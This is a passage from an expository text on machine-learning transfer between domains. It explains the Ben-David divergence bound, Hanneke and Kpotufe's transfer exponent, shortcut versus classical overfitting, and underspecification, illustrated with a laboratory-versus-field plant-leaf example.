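The best-known result on transfer between settings does take the kind of classifier into account. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a fixed class of classifiers H, such as all those with a single brightness boundary. For every classifier h in H,

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + d/2 + λ.

To find the divergence d, take each pair of classifiers in H and compare how often the two disagree in the source with how often they disagree in the target. d is twice the largest difference found for any pair. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is unrelated to the λ in the XOR model. Wang and colleagues write the bound without the half because they define the divergence without the factor of two.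 With finite samples, the bound has another term for the error in estimating the divergence.

The proof has three steps. Let h* be the classifier with the best joint error.

1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target inputs on which h and h* disagree.
2. The two classifiers' disagreement in the target exceeds their disagreement in the source by at most d/2.
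3. Their disagreement in the source is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

Adding these up gives the source error of h, half the divergence, and the two errors of h*, which together are λ.

The divergence is based on an absolute difference and the best joint error is a sum, so neither changes when source and target are swapped. Only the source error depends on the direction. The bound is therefore lower when the source is the domain with the lower in-domain error, which would usually be the one with clean laboratory data.

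This prediction is wrong in the leaf calculation. Let H contain only two rules, one that follows the lesion and one that follows the background. They disagree on 10.8% of laboratory leaves and 50% of field leaves, so half the divergence is 0.500 − 0.108 = 0.392. The lesion rule has the lowest joint error, 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20.

| Direction | Source error | Half the divergence | Best joint error | Bound | Actual target error |
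|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory to field | 0.01 | 0.392 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Field to laboratory | 0.10 | 0.392 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

The bound only sets a maximum error, so it holds in both directions even though it is higher for the direction that works better. It is even looser for the brightness boundaries. Half the divergence there is 0.5, so the bound is at least 50% in either direction, while the actual errors are 1% and 0.25%.

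The bound is still useful as a warning. If the best joint error is large, no classifier in H does well in both settings, so training on the source cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for the target. If another classifier can easily tell source inputs from target inputs, the divergence is large, so the bound guarantees little about error on the target.

Later work made the divergence directional. *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (2020) restricts the comparison to a smaller set of classifiers. In a problem with a single boundary, its measure correctly ranks the setting with more data near the boundary as the better source, which symmetric measures cannot do.

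### The transfer exponent

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, replaced the symmetric divergence with a condition that has a direction built in. For a classifier h, let E(h) be its excess error in a setting, which is its error minus the lowest error of any classifier in the class H. A number ρ is a transfer exponent from source to target if there is a constant C such that every h in H satisfies

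E_target(h)^ρ ≤ C × E_source(h).

If ρ is small, any classifier that is nearly optimal in the source must also be nearly optimal in the target. Swapping source and target changes the condition, so the exponent may differ. According to *Help Me Help You* (2024), if the density ratio is bounded, as it is from the wide setting to the narrow one, the condition holds with ρ = 1 and C equal to the largest ratio.

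The exponent determines how fast a classifier can improve in the target as the source data grow. If the same classifier is best in both settings, n source examples can reduce the excess target error to about

(D / n)^(1 / ((2 − β)ρ)),

where D measures how flexible the class H is (its VC dimension) and β ranges from 0 for very noisy source labels to 1 for clean ones. Hanneke and Kpotufe also prove that no method can do much better in general. With clean labels, n source examples are worth roughly n^(1/ρ) target examples.

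A variant of one of their examples shows how much the direction can matter. Suppose each leaf has a severity score between −1 and 1, and leaves with positive scores count as diseased. In the field, all scores are equally common. The laboratory collects mostly clear cases, so the density of leaves there is |s| at score s and falls to zero at the boundary, s = 0. A classifier that places the boundary at t instead of zero misclassifies a share |t|/2 of field leaves but only t²/2 of laboratory leaves.

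When a classifier is trained in the laboratory and used in the field, the square of its excess error in the field is t²/4. This is half its excess error in the laboratory, so ρ = 2, and ten thousand laboratory leaves help only about as much as 100 field leaves. In the other direction, ρ = 1/2, and field leaves are better training data for the laboratory than its own leaves are. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this super-transfer. With enough data, training in either setting leads to the right answer in the other, but going from laboratory to field takes far more data.

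That changes if the best classifiers for the two settings differ. The limit on the target error then includes the excess error that the source's best classifier makes in the target, which no amount of source data can reduce. In the leaf calculation with the shortcut, this excess is 40 points from laboratory to field and 9 points from field to laboratory, the same as the gaps to the target's own model.

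Researchers could distinguish these situations by enlarging the source dataset and measuring the gap each time. If the gap keeps shrinking, the source is merely inefficient. If it levels off well above zero, either the source supports the wrong rule or the training method keeps producing it. The second pattern seems to fit the lie-detecting probes that did not improve on other types of lie as their training sets grew.

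Coverage also affects how best to combine datasets. In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020), one setting can supply data in regions that matter to another without the reverse being true. The best combination of training sets therefore depends on the target and may exclude some sets, even if the same classifier is best in every setting. This may partly explain why a classifier trained on six leaf collections together did worse on PlantDoc than one trained on PlantDoc alone.

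The transfer exponent explains how direction can matter, but it is hard to measure for a deep network because the condition must hold for every classifier the network could represent. No experiment in the seven cases estimated it.

### Two meanings of overfitting

Researchers often say that a laboratory classifier has "overfitted" to the laboratory, as Singh and colleagues suggested for their models of emotion. The word has two meanings, which call for different tests. In the classical sense, a classifier overfits if it does well on its training examples but worse on new examples from the same setting, for instance because it has memorised individual photographs. In the second sense, which Piratla calls domain overfitting, a classifier does well on new examples from the same setting but relies on features that predict the label only in that setting.

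| | Training examples | New examples, same setting | Another setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical overfitting | High score | Low score | Low score |
| Domain overfitting | High score | High score | Low score |

Geirhos and colleagues make the same distinction between overfitting features and shortcut features. In one demonstration, they trained a network to tell stars from moons using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it did well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the shapes moved.

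The networks that Mohanty and colleagues trained on PlantVillage leaf photographs did badly on images from other sources. Classical overfitting cannot explain this, because the best network was almost perfect on held-out PlantVillage photographs.

More examples from the same setting reduce classical overfitting but do not remove a stable shortcut. To remove it, developers have to break its link with the label, for example by using domain randomisation or collecting data in other places. The two problems overlap when data are scarce, since a small sample contains many chance links between features and labels. Piratla therefore lists standard methods for reducing overfitting among the ways to make classifiers more robust to new settings.

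### Equal scores at home, different scores elsewhere

In the leaf calculation, the background predicts the label better than the lesion does in the laboratory data. Suppose instead that both cues agree with the label for every laboratory leaf. A classifier that follows either cue then scores 100% in the laboratory, and we cannot tell from the data which cue is right. If the lesion is just as reliable in the field but the background is useless, the classifier that follows the lesion scores 100% there and the one that follows the background scores 50%.

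D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many classifiers with about the same in-domain score. Which one it produces may depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random initial weights. They contrast this with structural failures, in which the best in-domain classifier has to use a misleading feature. For example, in one set of photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged suspicious. A network trained on those photographs gains accuracy by using the ink, which will be missing when the network has to make the judgement itself.

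The clearest experiment used genetic data to predict pressure inside the eye. Many genetic variants occur together so often that they are nearly interchangeable as predictors. The experiment compared 1,000 linear models, each using a different choice among these interchangeable variants. The models scored about the same on British participants but varied widely on participants the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, so choosing the best model on British data did little to find one that transferred.

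Deep networks are underspecified too. Fifty ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random starting point scored 75.9% on ImageNet, with a spread of 0.11 points, but D'Amour and colleagues found substantial differences between such networks on shifted images. In their mathematical analysis of a simplified network, a small input shift chosen to harm one trained network tripled its error but barely affected another with the same in-domain error.

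Training data can underspecify the rule a classifier should learn more in one setting than in the other. In a controlled laboratory, several cues often change together, so many rules fit the data. In the field, the cues vary more independently, so fewer rules score well, and those that do are more likely to work elsewhere. Underspecification also makes it unreliable to compare the two directions using one training run each, because different runs can learn different rules.

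Repeated training runs also help identify the cause of a failure. If classifiers with equal in-domain scores perform very differently in the target, the source data did not determine the right rule. If they all fail in the same way, the failure may be structural, or all the runs may have learned the same shortcut even though the data also support a better rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem suggests that this can happen because training can consistently favour the easier of two rules.

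### When the asymmetry should vanish or reverse

In the leaf calculation, training on field data transfers better only because the field data have no shortcut of their own. Suppose farmers usually photograph diseased leaves in close-up, so that leaf size in the picture matches the label 99% of the time in the field and 50% in the laboratory. Each classifier then scores 99% in its own setting and 50% in the other, so neither direction works better. Geirhos and colleagues expect most large real-world datasets to contain many shortcuts, because natural regularities such as cows standing on grass create them. In the courtroom clips, for example, the speaker's sex helps to predict the label.

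Noisy labels make field data less valuable and can also hide an asymmetry. Suppose that 20% of the field labels in the leaf calculation are wrong at random. With enough data, the best field classifier still relies on the lesion, but it agrees with only 74% of the field labels. The laboratory classifier still scores 50%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 24 even though transfer has not improved. Noise also slows learning. In Hanneke and Kpotufe's formula with ρ = 1, reducing the excess error to 1% takes on the order of 100 examples with clean labels and 10,000 with very noisy ones, ignoring the flexibility of the class. They note that clean laboratory data can therefore be better for training than noisy real-world data, even when the real world is the target.

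A small field dataset can contain shortcuts by chance. Suppose the photographs have 100 irrelevant features, each of which agrees with the label half the time. In a sample of ten field photographs, there is about a 55% chance that at least one of these features agrees with the label at least as often as the lesion does. In a sample of 100 photographs, this almost never happens. A classifier trained on ten varied photographs may therefore transfer worse than one trained on thousands of uniform ones.

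Clean recordings can also have an advantage because they contain more information. *Le Cam Distortion* (Akdemir, 2025) uses a statistical measure called deficiency, which is the smallest error possible when imitating data from one setting by processing data from another without knowing the labels. The deficiency is zero from clean to noisy recordings, because adding noise to a clean recording produces a realistic noisy one, but it is positive from noisy to clean, because the noise cannot be removed exactly. The paper's formula for how large this positive deficiency must be cannot be right for strong noise, since it gives values above the maximum of 1, but the asymmetry does not depend on the formula.

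The developer gains this advantage only by degrading the clean data to match the target. Otherwise, a classifier trained on clean images may fail on damaged ones, as happened in Shmelkov and colleagues' tests. Imitating the target's defects does not always help, though. In the painting study, adding blur and noise lowered the score.

If two settings define a label differently, better features cannot remove the resulting errors, and transfer works better toward the setting with fewer disputed cases. Suppose two hospitals disagree only about whether a faint shadow counts as pneumonia, and such shadows appear in 5% of X-rays at the first hospital and 20% at the second. A classifier that perfectly matches the first hospital's labels is wrong about 20% of the X-rays at the second, while one that perfectly matches the second hospital's labels is wrong about 5% at the first. A laboratory that collects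 mostly clear cases would resemble the first hospital, so transfer from field to laboratory would look better than the reverse, even though neither classifier had learned a shortcut.
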